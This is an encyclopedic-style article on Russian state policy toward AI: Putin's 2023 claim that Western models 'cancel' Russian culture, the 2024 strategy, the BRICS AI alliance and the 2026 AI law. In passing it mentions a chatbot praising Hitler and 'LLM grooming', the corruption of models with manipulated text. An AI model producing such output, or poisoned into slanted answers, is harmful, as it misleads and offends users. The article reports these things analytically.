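# Putin and the Russian state on Western AI "cancelling" Russian culture

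## The November 2023 speech and its background

On 24 November 2023 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told an artificial intelligence (AI) conference in Moscow that Western search engines and generative AI models often treat Russian culture selectively and sometimes "simply ignore and cancel" it. He called the dominance of this foreign technology in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous, and inadmissible", in the Associated Press translation published in Euronews' *Vladimir Putin plans AI boost in Russia to fight 'unacceptable and dangerous'* (2023). He also promised a new national strategy for AI. In the three years since, the Russian state has revised that strategy and backed an AI alliance centred on the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It has also proposed limits on foreign models, citing "traditional values".

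The speech lasted more than half an hour, and much of it concerned medicine, schools, public administration and supercomputers. On culture, Putin gave the example of a machine that works on a creative task "using only English-language data", which he said suits the developers and brings them some advantage. He said an algorithm can then signal to the machine that Russia, with its science, music and literature, does not exist. According to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), a summary of the speech by an independent Russian news outlet, he added that the same thing could happen to other cultures.

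### Traditional values and cancelling

In Russian politics, "traditional values" is short for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a list that Putin approved by decree on 9 November 2022. Some of the values, such as life, dignity, human rights, mercy and justice, would fit in almost any constitution. Others concern the nation and the collective, including patriotism, service to the Fatherland, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples. The list also includes a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. *Consolidation of traditional values in the legislation of Russia*, a Russian legal analysis, treats the list as an innovation because earlier Russian law had not set down moral values directly.

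The decree also lists threats to these values, starting with terrorist and extremist organisations and going on to the United States, other "unfriendly" states and "a number of transnational corporations", as the state news agency TASS reported in *Russia views actions of US, unfriendly states as threat to traditional values* (2022). The clause does not mention AI, but it easily covers an American company that makes language models (AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that learn from large amounts of text to produce text). The idea that values are a matter of security is older than the decree. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) traces it through Russian military publications back to at least 2014.

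The state presents its policy as protecting an inheritance, while critics see it as a method of rule. In *Consolidating Values to Consolidate Power in Russia*, the political scientist Katie Stewart (2023) argues that the policy strengthens Putin's hold on power and helps to justify the war in Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) interprets the decree as a commitment to police public morality and ideology, which the Russian constitution forbids. The state's claim to guard culture does have some public support. In a survey that Stewart commissioned in six regions in 2016, 91% of the 1,406 respondents said the government plays an important role in preserving history and memory, compared with 77% for infrastructure. Fewer respondents, 55%, fully agreed that Russia is better than most other countries, and the figure was 49% in Karelia, on the Finnish border.

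The term "cancelling" is borrowed from English, where to cancel someone is to withdraw support or a platform from them because of something they said or did. In Russian official speech since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it has come to mean the West's exclusion or erasure of Russia and its culture. In March 2022 Putin complained on television that the West was trying to cancel a thousand-year-old culture and that Tchaikovsky, Shostakovich and Rachmaninov were being removed from concert posters. Some Western organisers did drop Russian works and performers in those months. But Russian officials who use the term this way treat boycotts, sanctions and neglect as one hostile policy, and leave out the invasion that prompted the boycotts. The term also implies intent, whereas a language model may omit a poet simply because few pages mention the poet.

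### AI Journey and the Russian models of 2023

Putin spoke at AI Journey, the yearly Moscow AI conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber, where he gives his main speeches on AI. Exactly a year earlier, he had spoken there about adopting AI. TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade* reported a goal of bringing AI into the whole economy, social services and public administration by the end of the decade. Speeches at the conference can lead to official orders. In January 2023 Putin approved a list of instructions arising from the 2022 conference, the Kremlin's *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023). One gave the government until 15 April to make the use of modern technology, including AI, compulsory for companies that receive federal subsidies.

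Sber, which ran the event, was developing a competitor to the Western models that Putin criticised there. Its chief executive, German Gref, moderated the session (Electronics Era, *By Implementing AI Into all Spheres of Life*, 2023). In April 2023 Sber had announced its own language model, GigaChat, though only in test mode (AFP, in The Moscow Times, 2023). The technology company Yandex followed with YandexGPT on 17 May (Arefeva, *The Problem of Artificially Intelligent Construction of Reality in Global Search Engines*, 2024), and the two models became the best-known Russian rivals to Western ones. Putin praised both, along with the companies' image generators, Kandinsky and Shedevrum, and said that Russia was one of the few countries with generative technology of its own (TASS, *Putin highlights need to strengthen Russia’s competitive advantage in AI industry*).

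### How a language model takes on facts and values

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers set in two main stages. The complaint about Russian culture could apply to either stage.

The longer stage is training on text. The model processes a huge amount of writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's numbers slightly so that the word that actually follows would have received a higher probability. Nobody enters facts one at a time. If thousands of pages state that Pushkin wrote *Eugene Onegin*, the model ends up giving "Pushkin" a high probability when a user asks who wrote it. The model may retain little about a minor poet from Murmansk who is mentioned on only three pages, and may give a plausible but wrong name when asked.

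Training reduces the average error over all the text, so common material counts for more than rare material. If, to use invented figures, 90% of the text were English and 2% Russian, an improvement on English would lower the average error forty-five times as much as an equal improvement on Russian. In practice Russian's disadvantage is smaller, because much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others. Some disadvantage remains, especially for facts that appear only on Russian pages.

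Language models absorb an outlook along with facts, because a text that reports an event also chooses words for it. In *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ* ("On the ideological biases of generative AI"), which discusses ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine, two Moscow scholars, Байша and Трофимов (2026), argue that a model trained on Western media may reproduce a Western-centred account of world events. Anyone who can publish enough text can influence models in the same way. Re: Russia describes "LLM grooming", the corruption of language models with manipulated material.

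In the second stage, tuning, developers adjust a model already trained on text. They write sample answers, or pay people to choose the better of two answers, and then adjust the model to favour answers of that kind. The guidelines for this work contain judgements about what is offensive, what is in dispute and when the model should refuse. A company in California and a company in Moscow will write different guidelines, and either set can change what a Russian user reads without removing any fact from the model. In *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth*, Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the group Policy Genome, reports that Yandex's assistant Alice blames Ukraine for the war, an answer he attributes to training. Western companies also add safeguards, and *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) examined whether these suppress information about the Russian government in ChatGPT,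 Bing Chat and Google's Bard.

Putin mentioned search engines in the same sentence as generative models, but search engines rank pages that already exist. A search engine can place a Russian source on the tenth page of results, where a patient reader can still find it. A chatbot may omit the source and give no sign that anything is missing.

### Four claims in one passage

Putin's remarks on culture combine four claims that need different kinds of evidence. The most concrete is that models working from English-language text leave Russia out. A modest version of this follows from the mix of training data, since a model built largely from English will have less information on untranslated writers, local history and songs that survive mainly on Russian pages. The version in the speech, in which the data is "only" English and Russia does not exist, is much harder to defend. A chatbot that answers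 in Russian, as ChatGPT did in 2023, must have learned from Russian text, and much has been written about Tolstoy in English. The same problem arises inside Russia, where a model trained on plenty of Russian text but little Tatar or Buryat would leave out those literatures much as Putin said English-language models leave out Russia's.

Deliberate selectivity is a more serious charge than neglect. Scarce data can shrink a culture's place in a model without anyone intending it, but Putin's description of an algorithm telling a machine that Russia does not exist sounds like someone's decision. Proving this would require finding a filter, a tuning guideline or a choice of sources that singled Russia out. The motive Putin offered was the developers' convenience and benefit. Convenience explains neglect much better than it explains hostility, and the word "cancel" does not distinguish between them.

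Putin's claim about norms was better supported. He said that many modern systems learn from Western data, serve the Western market and reflect those parts of Western ethics and public policy "to which we object". Tuning a chatbot does require choosing norms, and American companies wrote the guidelines for the best-known chatbots of the time. In press accounts of the speech, Putin does not specify which norms he meant. They may include norms that conflict with Russian law, which bans "propaganda of nontraditional sexual relations". Parliament extended that ban from children to adults in 2022.

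The remaining claim, that foreign dominance of AI is dangerous, does not depend on how any model answers. A government could object to relying on foreign AI even if every answer about Pushkin were perfect, because a foreign supplier can withdraw its service or obey its own government's orders. Proof that one chatbot slights Russian literature would also be weak evidence of a risk to national security.

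Putin's wording was firmer on some points than on others, and translation makes the differences harder to see. He said outright that Western systems ignore and cancel Russian culture, qualifying this only with "often" and "sometimes". AFP's version in The Moscow Times narrows the claim to "some Western search engines, as well as some generative models", but the AP translation does not. In *AI opens ‘new chapter’ of human existence* (2023), the state broadcaster RT has Western systems cancelling "for instance, Russian culture", which makes Russia one example among several. Putin was more tentative about xenophobia, saying in the AP translation that AI made to Western standards "could be xenophobic". Meduza's introduction states that Western programs "are" xenophobic, though the summary beneath it says only that such xenophobia can arise. Similarly, the Reuters report in The Express Tribune,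 *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023), has Western algorithms treating Russia as non-existent, while the AP quotation says that an algorithm "can" give a machine that message. Every version has Putin condemning foreign dominance without qualification.

None of these reports mentions Putin naming a Western model or citing a test, question or wrong answer that listeners could check. The only models he names in them are Russian. Researchers have since asked both Russian and Western models questions about Russia.

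### What Putin proposed

Putin proposed building Russian alternatives. He said bans were pointless because a technology that one country forbids "will develop elsewhere" and leave that country behind. He was responding to calls, mostly from abroad, for a pause in work on the most powerful AI. His remark was about developing AI, and he did not say whether Russians should be free to use foreign products. He predicted that international safety rules would come once governments felt the threat of uncontrolled AI.

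Putin wanted libraries, archives and authorities at all levels to supply training material promptly and free of charge, according to TASS's *West’s monopoly on AI 'dangerous'*. This modest proposal was the one that best fits the complaint about data. He also wanted specialists in the humanities to join the work, and cited as an example the national collection of the Russian language that Yandex had prepared with institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences. If Russian text is scarce in a usable form, digitising more of it is sensible, and could also improve foreign models if their developers could use the material.

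Putin turned to traditional culture for ethics. According to Meduza's summary, he described it as the regulator of technological progress and invoked the ideals of Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov, and of the science-fiction writers Belyayev and Yefremov. He said Russian models should reflect the heritage and wisdom "of all world civilizations", with traditional values and the languages of Russia's peoples as "the foundation". Both aims can be met in the training text, but they may conflict in tuning, because a developer has to decide what the model will say when another civilisation's view of family, faith or history contradicts the official list of values.

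Putin said he would soon approve a new edition of the national AI strategy, which was to include the practical measures. He signed it in February 2024. Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* lists the measures as more research on generative AI and language models, access to supercomputers for Russian scientists, special terms for students and schoolchildren, and at least a tenfold increase in supercomputer capacity. Putin also mentioned Russia's coming BRICS presidency as an occasion to study the ethical questions.

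### Dubow's reading and the Kremlin's case

Eight days after the speech, the commentator Ben Dubow sharply criticised it in *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators* (2023). He argued that Russia might have become a leader in AI if it had adopted measures like those in the speech a decade earlier and stayed out of Ukraine. In his account, the war had driven away skilled workers, strained the budget, brought sanctions on the chips that AI requires and cut Russian researchers off from colleagues abroad. The Kremlin had set aside 5.2 billion roubles, about $57 million, for AI research in 2024. The US government had spent fifty times as much in 2022, and American venture capital firms had spent several times more than the government. Reuters and AFP also mentioned the departure of specialists and the effect of sanctions in their reports on the speech.

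Dubow also argued that Putin was right to worry about models trained in the West, because they can threaten his rule. In Dubow's view, what Putin called ethics would in practice mean standards that keep AI in the service of authoritarian government, and China had already shown how to write them. Under the Chinese rules that Dubow describes, developers sample their training text and reject any source in which more than 5% of the samples contain forbidden content. They then test the finished model with thousands of questions on banned subjects. The model may refuse no more than 5% of sensitive questions, because users turn to foreign rivals when a chatbot keeps refusing to answer. Dubow was sure that the Russian models of the day would fail this test, and expected Russia to import Chinese models and accept being the junior partner.

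The Kremlin's argument does not depend on Russian AI being strong. Putin told the conference that cultural and spiritual heritage is "the key factor in preserving national identity", and so in preserving the diversity of the world. If people come to learn their history and literature from AI models, a culture that is poorly represented in those models will lose influence, even if no one intended it. Many governments that have no quarrel with the West could make the same argument. Dubow's article also understates the argument about dependence. Russia had just lost access to foreign chips, so it had good reason to fear relying on foreign software too. Dubow would answer, correctly, that the invasion caused that loss, but the dependence is still real, and importing a Chinese model would not remove it.

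Dubow and Putin agree that a model reflects the norms of the people who made it. Putin sees those norms as a threat to a culture, while Dubow sees them as a threat to a government's control of information. The two are hard to separate because the official list of values to be protected includes patriotism and historical memory. The state's actions should show which concern is driving it. If it fears cultural loss, it would spend on archives, translation and Russia's smaller languages, but if it fears for Putin's rule, it would focus first on chatbots' answers about the war and the president.

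## The 2024 strategy and the BRICS AI alliance

On 15 February 2024, twelve weeks after the speech, Putin signed Decree 124, which amended the national AI strategy. Much of the drafting probably came before the speech, so the timing is weak evidence that the new text was a response to the cancelling of Russian culture. Evgeny Osadchuk works for Digital Economy, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and officials. In *On the main trends for the development of artificial intelligence technologies as a research tool* (2025), Osadchuk writes that the organisation's AI working group took an active part in the revision during 2023. In the November speech, Putin gave a technical reason for the revision, saying the strategy needed substantial amendments "given a swift growth in technologies", Interfax reported.

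### The 2019 strategy

Putin approved the original strategy, a plan for growth and technological independence, by Decree 490 in October 2019. Its stated aims were to improve people's lives, ensure national security and public order, and build a competitive economy with a leading position in AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) and noted that its goals for 2024 and 2030 were qualitative.

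Two passages in the 2019 text come close to Putin's later complaint. Point 16 is a warning that a few leading companies were working to secure their dominance of the world market and raising barriers against everyone else. Under point 8, a system needs a representative, relevant and correctly labelled data set to reach an unbiased result. The text does not combine these points into an argument that dominant foreign companies were training models on data that left Russia out. Dominance appears in it as a market problem, and bias as an engineering problem.

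The 2019 strategy also described the home market more confidently than Putin did in 2023. Point 15 cited search services and social networks as examples of Russian products that led the market in Russia and in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of former Soviet states. Putin later included search engines in his complaint about foreign dominance.

Point 19 lists seven principles. Six cover human rights, security, transparency, competition between Russian organisations, close links between research and industry, and "reasonable thrift", which means using existing policy measures first. The other, technological sovereignty, is that Russia should have the necessary degree of independence in AI, partly by giving preference to Russian technology. Traditional values are not on the list. Technological sovereignty also differs from Putin's later demand, because a Russian model that gave the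 same answers as ChatGPT would satisfy it.

Only those carrying out the strategy must comply with the principles. Under point 3, the strategy is the basis for federal and regional programmes and for the plans of state corporations and companies in which the state holds shares. It also applies to other organisations' strategic documents, so far as these deal with AI. Sber, as a state-controlled bank, clearly had to take account of it. The strategy contained no instructions for American companies on how their chatbots should answer Russian users, and it placed no restrictions on those users.

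The 2019 strategy gave the state a large role in handling data. CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) compared it with an executive order that Donald Trump signed the same year. The American order opened government data to private developers, while the Russian strategy promised public authorities and organisations "priority access" to public platforms. CSET pointed out that these platforms could hold much more than the government's own data.

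### What Decree 124 changed

The amendments ran to about 40 pages, by TASS's estimate, and most of them concerned money, equipment, skills and regulation. In *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), three lawyers and policy specialists at Sberbank, list eight new sections, on subjects from support for developers to international cooperation. They also count ten new definitions, including "large generative models" and "trustworthy AI", and 28 areas in which the state should develop regulation, up from 9 in the original. The counts are a matter of record, but their praise for the strategy's balance deserves some caution because Sberbank stands to gain from a strategy that favours Russian language models.

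Under the new measures, the state would guarantee demand for cloud computing and offer providers cheap loans for equipment. Start-ups would get help with exports and investment. Companies would have to adopt AI to receive subsidies, a condition that Putin had ordered the government in January 2023 to prepare. The strategy also provides for the "development and adaptation" of large language models. According to Osadchuk, it also supports research centres, of which Russia had twelve, and work towards "strong" AI, a hypothetical system that could learn and solve problems across as many fields as a person can.

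Most of the targets that TASS reported are economic. Annual sales of AI development and related services should reach at least 60 billion roubles by 2030, five times the 2022 figure of 12 billion. The number of AI graduates should rise from 3,000 a year to 15,500. The Institute of the Information Society, a Russian research body, reported in *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024) that carrying out the strategy could be worth up to 11.2 trillion roubles to the economy as a whole. That estimate includes the gains to companies that use AI, so it is not comparable with the sales target.

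One target is to raise the share of citizens who trust AI from 55% in 2022 to at least 80% in 2030. A survey would measure whether Russians feel comfortable with AI, but not whether a chatbot gives accurate answers about Russian literature or reflects anybody's values. Foreign models could even help meet the target if Russians used and trusted them.

The complaint about foreign states in Decree 124 is nearly the reverse of the one in Putin's speech. Putin objected that Russians were exposed to too much Western AI, whereas the strategy's new text blames "unfriendly countries" for restricting Russia's access to AI technology through unfair competition. It links their sanctions and other market changes in 2022 and 2023 to a shortage of computing power, skilled staff and Russian AI products. The two complaints are compatible, since a country can lack American chips while its citizens use American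 chatbots, but they lead to different policies. More chips and engineers would address the complaint in the strategy, but addressing the one in the speech would also require decisions about what answers a model should give.

On that question the strategy was permissive. According to Neznamov and colleagues, its aims for large generative models were to remove unjustified restrictions, settle the limits of developers' liability and make it easier to train models on large amounts of data. A government that put ideological control first would be unlikely to start by relaxing the rules for the technology. At a government session on AI in September 2023, two months before Putin's speech, the stated goal was to make Russia a "comfortable jurisdiction" for developing safe AI.

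### The place of traditional values in the strategy

Decree 124 added openness, continuity, protection and reliable source data to the principles in point 19. It did not add traditional values. Neznamov and colleagues do not mention values in their summary of the amendments either, although they report new work on the rules of AI ethics. The principle of reliable source data is the closest to Putin's complaint about English-language training text, but reliable data can still contain very little about Russia.

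Officials still had reason to consider traditional values when they planned AI projects. The 2022 decree on values, *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809*, rests on the same 2014 law on strategic planning as the AI strategy, so it was already part of state policy whether or not the strategy repeated it. Martynova and Shcherbovich (2024), in *Digital transformation in Russia*, treat traditional values and "ontological security", roughly a society's confidence in its own identity, as official narratives that have significantly influenced Russian regulation in recent years.

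In early 2024 the Kremlin had done little to connect Putin's complaint about culture with its AI strategy, which was about capacity. Legislation specifically about AI took up traditional values later. According to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, a hostile account from a country at war with Russia, the AI law that Russia's parliament passed in July 2026 includes respect for those values among its principles.

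### Worldview sovereignty

Putin said at the next AI Journey conference, on 11 December 2024, that Russia needed its own research in the new generation of AI for the sake of its scientific, technological and "worldview sovereignty", his term for a country's control over the values and outlook built into the AI it uses. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (2024), he argued that people still set most of the principles on which AI works, and that they are guided by their own values, language, culture, history and national interests. He concluded that Russia must therefore create the technology itself, together with any foreigners willing to help, if it is to determine its own future.

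Putin's tone had changed since 2023. In this speech he did not mention the West or the United States, or accuse anyone of cancelling Russian culture. His new argument is stronger than the 2023 accusation because it does not depend on developers being hostile towards Russia, and would apply just as well to a model from a friendly country.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also requires that a model's outlook change its users' outlook enough to affect a country's future. Putin offered no evidence for this. A chatbot's views on history will make up most of its answer to a pupil who asks it to explain the Second World War, but may never come up for people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet.

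The argument also doesn't show that Russia has to build its models from scratch. A Russian company could download a model that a foreign developer had published and tune it to Russian guidelines on Russian computers. The foreign developer could not then withdraw the model or change its answers. The strategy provides for adapting language models as well as developing them. Osadchuk gives the example of iFORA, a research assistant that the Higher School of Economics in Moscow made partly by further training open language models. Putin could reply that tuning leaves traces of the original training, and that a model may revert to a foreign view of an event the Russian developers never thought to check. That is a fair reply, but it also applies to some models made in Russia, because a model trained partly on text written by ChatGPT could pick up American assumptions.

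It is also unclear whose values a national model would have. Putin said that the work should rest on the legacy of Russian philosophers, secular and religious thinkers, historians and linguists, along with mathematicians such as Andrei Kolmogorov. These people had very different worldviews, so someone at Sber or Yandex would have to choose between them when writing the model's guidelines. The state would be in a strong position to influence that choice.

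Later in the speech, Putin praised a Sber language model for sorting the millions of questions that Russians send to Direct Line, his annual phone-in programme. He said the model would give officials an "almost complete, objective, and comprehensive picture" of what people cared about. He did not apply his own argument to Sber's work for the Kremlin. If a model reflects its developers' values and interests, these can also affect how it groups complaints about roads, courts or the war.

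Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin made a simpler claim in 2024, that GigaChat and ChatGPT differ on good and evil. His claim is easier to test than Putin's argument because a researcher can give both models the same moral questions and compare the answers. The result would depend heavily on the questions. Both models' answers might treat theft and cruelty as wrong but differ on same-sex marriage or the duty to fight for one's country. Whether that amounts to a different idea of good and evil depends partly on how important one considers the disputed points.

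### The BRICS AI alliance

Putin mentioned Russia's coming chairmanship of BRICS in his 2023 speech. He then ordered the government and the foreign ministry to put AI ethics, "balanced regulation" and scientific cooperation on the agenda of the 2024 BRICS meetings, with a deadline of 1 March, according to a TASS report carried by Nairobi Business Monthly (2024). The new activities in the amended strategy also include promoting Russian technology and ethical standards abroad, according to the summary by Neznamov and colleagues.

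Putin announced the BRICS AI alliance, called the AI Alliance Network in English, at AI Journey in December 2024, near the end of the speech on worldview sovereignty. He described it as an alliance of national AI associations and development institutions from the BRICS countries "and other interested states". According to Deccan Herald's *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance, Putin says* (2024), Sberbank said the alliance would include national associations from Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates had joined BRICS that year, but Sberbank did not name associations from any of them.

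The alliance's members are not governments, which limits what it can do. Russia's national association, which Putin thanked in the same speech, is a group that the country's largest technology companies had founded at AI Journey five years earlier. Such bodies can share research, run joint projects and recommend standards, but they cannot sign treaties, lift export controls or require a Brazilian ministry to buy a Russian model.

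Putin said Russia would give countries of the "Global South and East" advice and technical help, and pursue joint projects based on equal access to knowledge and technology. It was also ready to help create generative models in languages other than Russian. He said the algorithms should be "clear, open, and unbiased" and take account of each civilisation's history, identity and traditions. He also proposed an international session in Russia on the future of AI, and hoped to borrow from his partners' achievements. Sanctions had sharply reduced Russia's access to advanced chips, which gave it its own reasons for wanting partners, as StratNews Global's *Putin Announces AI Alliance Network With BRICS Nations* pointed out.

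At the same conference, the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund, launched a second alliance with a very similar name, BRICS+AI. Fana's *Russia announces BRICS+AI alliance* (2024), a report by an Ethiopian broadcaster, puts its membership at more than 20 companies from Russia, China, India, Brazil, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The wider group of supporters included universities, drug developers, telecommunications companies and makers of electric batteries, few of which work to protect a national literature.

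Cooperation within BRICS has since grown through other bodies. In July 2025 a forum in Shanghai launched the BRICS AI Industry Collaboration Network. The forum focused on open-source software, industrial uses and governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). One participant presented a database for companies expanding abroad, which covers AI policies, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries. China has much stronger models than Russia and can offer BRICS partners many of the same things without Russia's involvement.

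### What the other members want

News reports, such as TRT World's *Russia announces AI alliance with BRICS, partners to challenge US dominance* (2024), presented the Russian alliance as a challenge to American power. But a country can want less American dominance without sharing Putin's complaint about values. It may just want cheaper models, more chips or a second supplier.

The July 2025 BRICS joint statement on AI governance is better evidence of what the members agree on, because it sets out their governments' shared position. In it, they assert that all countries have the right to develop, use and benefit from AI, whatever their stage of economic development. They also call for cooperation to give countries access to AI technology and "critical components", and for developing countries to have fair and secure access to good data. Russia can support all of this, and the call for access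 to components is close to the grievance in Decree 124. But a Brazilian or Ethiopian official could support that call without any interest in Russia's quarrel with the West.

The foreign guests who spoke after Putin in December 2024 also kept to practical subjects. Aisha Bin Bishr, who founded Dubai's smart-city project, described a plan that had identified 52 uses for AI in areas such as government services, transport and health care. Song Haitao, the president of an AI research institute in Shanghai, spoke about using AI in industry and training officials from other countries. This is weak evidence about their views on culture, since German Gref, who chaired the session, had asked them about city management and public administration.

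Part of Putin's argument could still appeal to other members. India and South Africa have many languages with far less text online than Russian has, and their speakers have at least as much reason as Russians to worry about what a model leaves out. Putin's offer to help build models in other languages addresses that concern. His official list of traditional values is harder for other countries to adopt. Partners may all approve of strong families, patriotism and historical memory, but their historical memories differ and they are patriotic about different countries. Members can agree more easily on access to AI than on morality, and according to World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too*, the group's growing influence over AI rules depends on its members aligning their approaches.

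Worldview sovereignty also limits Russia's role. If a country must create its own models to control its future, a Brazilian who relies on GigaChat has the same problem as a Russian who relies on ChatGPT. Russian help would fit Putin's principle only if the partner country chose the training text, wrote the tuning guidelines and could keep running the model without Sber.

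## Proposed limits on foreign models and support for Russian ones

In July 2025 Russia and Belarus announced plans for a joint AI system grounded in traditional values. Sergei Glazyev, secretary of the Union State, the two countries' bloc, said it would be a sovereign system that people could trust to provide "objective information". According to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'*, Glazyev worried most about young people, whom he considered vulnerable to manipulation by foreign models. He named Chinese models as well as American ones, whereas Putin's 2023 complaint was about the West.

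Glazyev also said that a prominent Western chatbot had glorified fascism in tests, but he gave no example. He may have meant Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which praised Hitler in several posts that month. He also did not define traditional values. Russia's official list comes from a Russian decree, so a joint model would need a version that Belarus also accepted.

### The task force and the presidential commission

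At AI Journey on 19 November 2025, Putin said language models had become one of the most important tools for spreading information and could influence people's worldviews, and with them the "semantic space" of entire countries. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* quotes him calling Russian generative AI a matter of "state, technological, and, I would say, value-based sovereignty". He wanted Russian specialists to train and supervise the whole range of models at every stage, including tests of the finished product.

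Most of Putin's requests were organisational. He called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models and focus on data centres and nearby energy sources, such as small nuclear power stations (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025). The government already had an analytical centre for AI, but he thought it lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry (law firm KKMP, *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*, 2025). He also ordered a national plan for using generative AI, broken down by industry and region. Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reports that he saw the plan as the main way to create demand for Russian models.

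Putin said that state governance, security and law enforcement should rely solely on Russian technology, according to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions* (2025). But he also warned that regulation had slowed AI in some other countries, and asked officials to remove legal barriers quickly. It is hard to supervise models' output without regulating their developers, and the same conflict appeared in the following year's legislation.

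On 26 February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI. The decree's stated purpose, quoted in Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), is to make policy more efficient in developing AI and introducing it into the economy, social services and public administration, and the quoted passage does not mention values.

### The March 2026 draft

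On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law that would have allowed the state to restrict foreign models. Andrew Osborn reported for Reuters two days later that the draft's key clause would have let the state prohibit or restrict the operation of "cross-border artificial intelligence technologies" "in cases specified by the legislation of the Russian Federation". The clause left those cases to other legislation, so it would not have banned any product by itself.

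Kirill Dyakov, a technology lawyer quoted by the state news agency RIA, said the clause covered all foreign models that send users' queries and dialogues to developers abroad, and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. He thought Russian companies and agencies could still safely use downloadable Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, because the data would stay on the Russian organisations' own servers.

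The draft defined cross-border technology more broadly than Dyakov did. According to KKMP's Russian-language summary, *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), a technology was cross-border if its creation, use, transfer or destruction involved the people, organisations or territory of two or more states. Qwen meets that definition when a Russian bank runs it, wherever the data goes, and so does GigaChat when a customer in Minsk uses it. With a definition this broad, whoever wrote the later rules would have chosen which models to restrict.

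The draft would also impose duties on all AI services in Russia. Chatbot owners would have to forbid unlawful use, tell people they were dealing with AI, and build in mechanisms to limit material that contradicted Russian law. Services would have to put both a visible label and a machine-readable one on generated material. Large platforms would have to check for these labels and, if one was missing, either add it or delete the material.

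A service with more than 500,000 Russian users a day would also have to keep their data in Russia for three years, according to RIA. Osborn pointed out that Western technology companies have refused such demands before. The rule could therefore have pushed ChatGPT out of Russia even if no official had invoked the cross-border clause.

Under the draft, state information systems and important state-owned infrastructure could use only "trusted" models. These would have to process data only in Russia and meet the security requirements of the Federal Security Service (FSB) and one other agency. The draft did not apply to AI used for defence, state security or law enforcement.

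Respect for traditional values was one of seven principles in the draft, along with human rights and technological independence. KKMP lists no duty for a chatbot's owner to promote these values, but reports that the government would choose a body to assess compliance with "value criteria". Traditional values could also have affected chatbots through the duty to follow Russian law, which bans LGBT "propaganda". The ministry defended its rules as protecting people from "covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms".

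The penalties relied largely on existing law. Developers and service owners would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their product could produce an unlawful result, unless they proved they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it. Officials could inspect operators and issue binding orders. www1.ru (2026) lists the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance in crimes among the draft's main provisions, but KKMP does not mention it. For an American company with no staff or assets in Russia, the most serious penalty would have been a ban.

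### From restrictions to support

Public consultation ran until 15 April. During that time, at a Kremlin meeting with IT companies and officials, Putin demanded that Russia carry out the full cycle of developing and training its main models without regard to foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). The meeting's main topic was how to link AI to national defence.

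But the drafters scaled back the draft law. Businesses had raised significant objections, and in May the government removed limits on the data developers could use for training, National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. A presidential council on civil law also objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. By June the drafters had cut the text to 13 pages and turned it from a law controlling the whole market into one supporting large Russian models, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

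The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted this version on 8 July. Putin signed it, and it appeared on the government's legal portal on 26 July. It no longer included the power to ban cross-border AI, the category of trusted models or the provisions on liability, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also made labels optional for users. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that the law does not prohibit foreign neural networks and that the government had revised it in response to suggestions from business, according to a Cryptopolitan report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

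The July law therefore does not ban ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but the March proposal may still be under consideration. Denuo treats the law as an amended version of the March draft. But nine days after the Duma vote, the law firm Firm.One published *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), which cites the March draft as an example of federal laws still in preparation. If Firm.One is right, the restriction could return in a separate law.

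The July law covers only models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national". For a sovereign model, a Russian-controlled company must carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open-source licence, so a Russian company can build one on Qwen or DeepSeek. In both cases the developer must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia.

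Both kinds of model must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and traditional values. The government will set the procedure, and this part of the law takes effect on 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The law therefore drops the proposed limits on foreign models, and OpenAI will not have to pass the check, but Sber and Yandex will if they want state support. Grigorenko said in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) that the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color".

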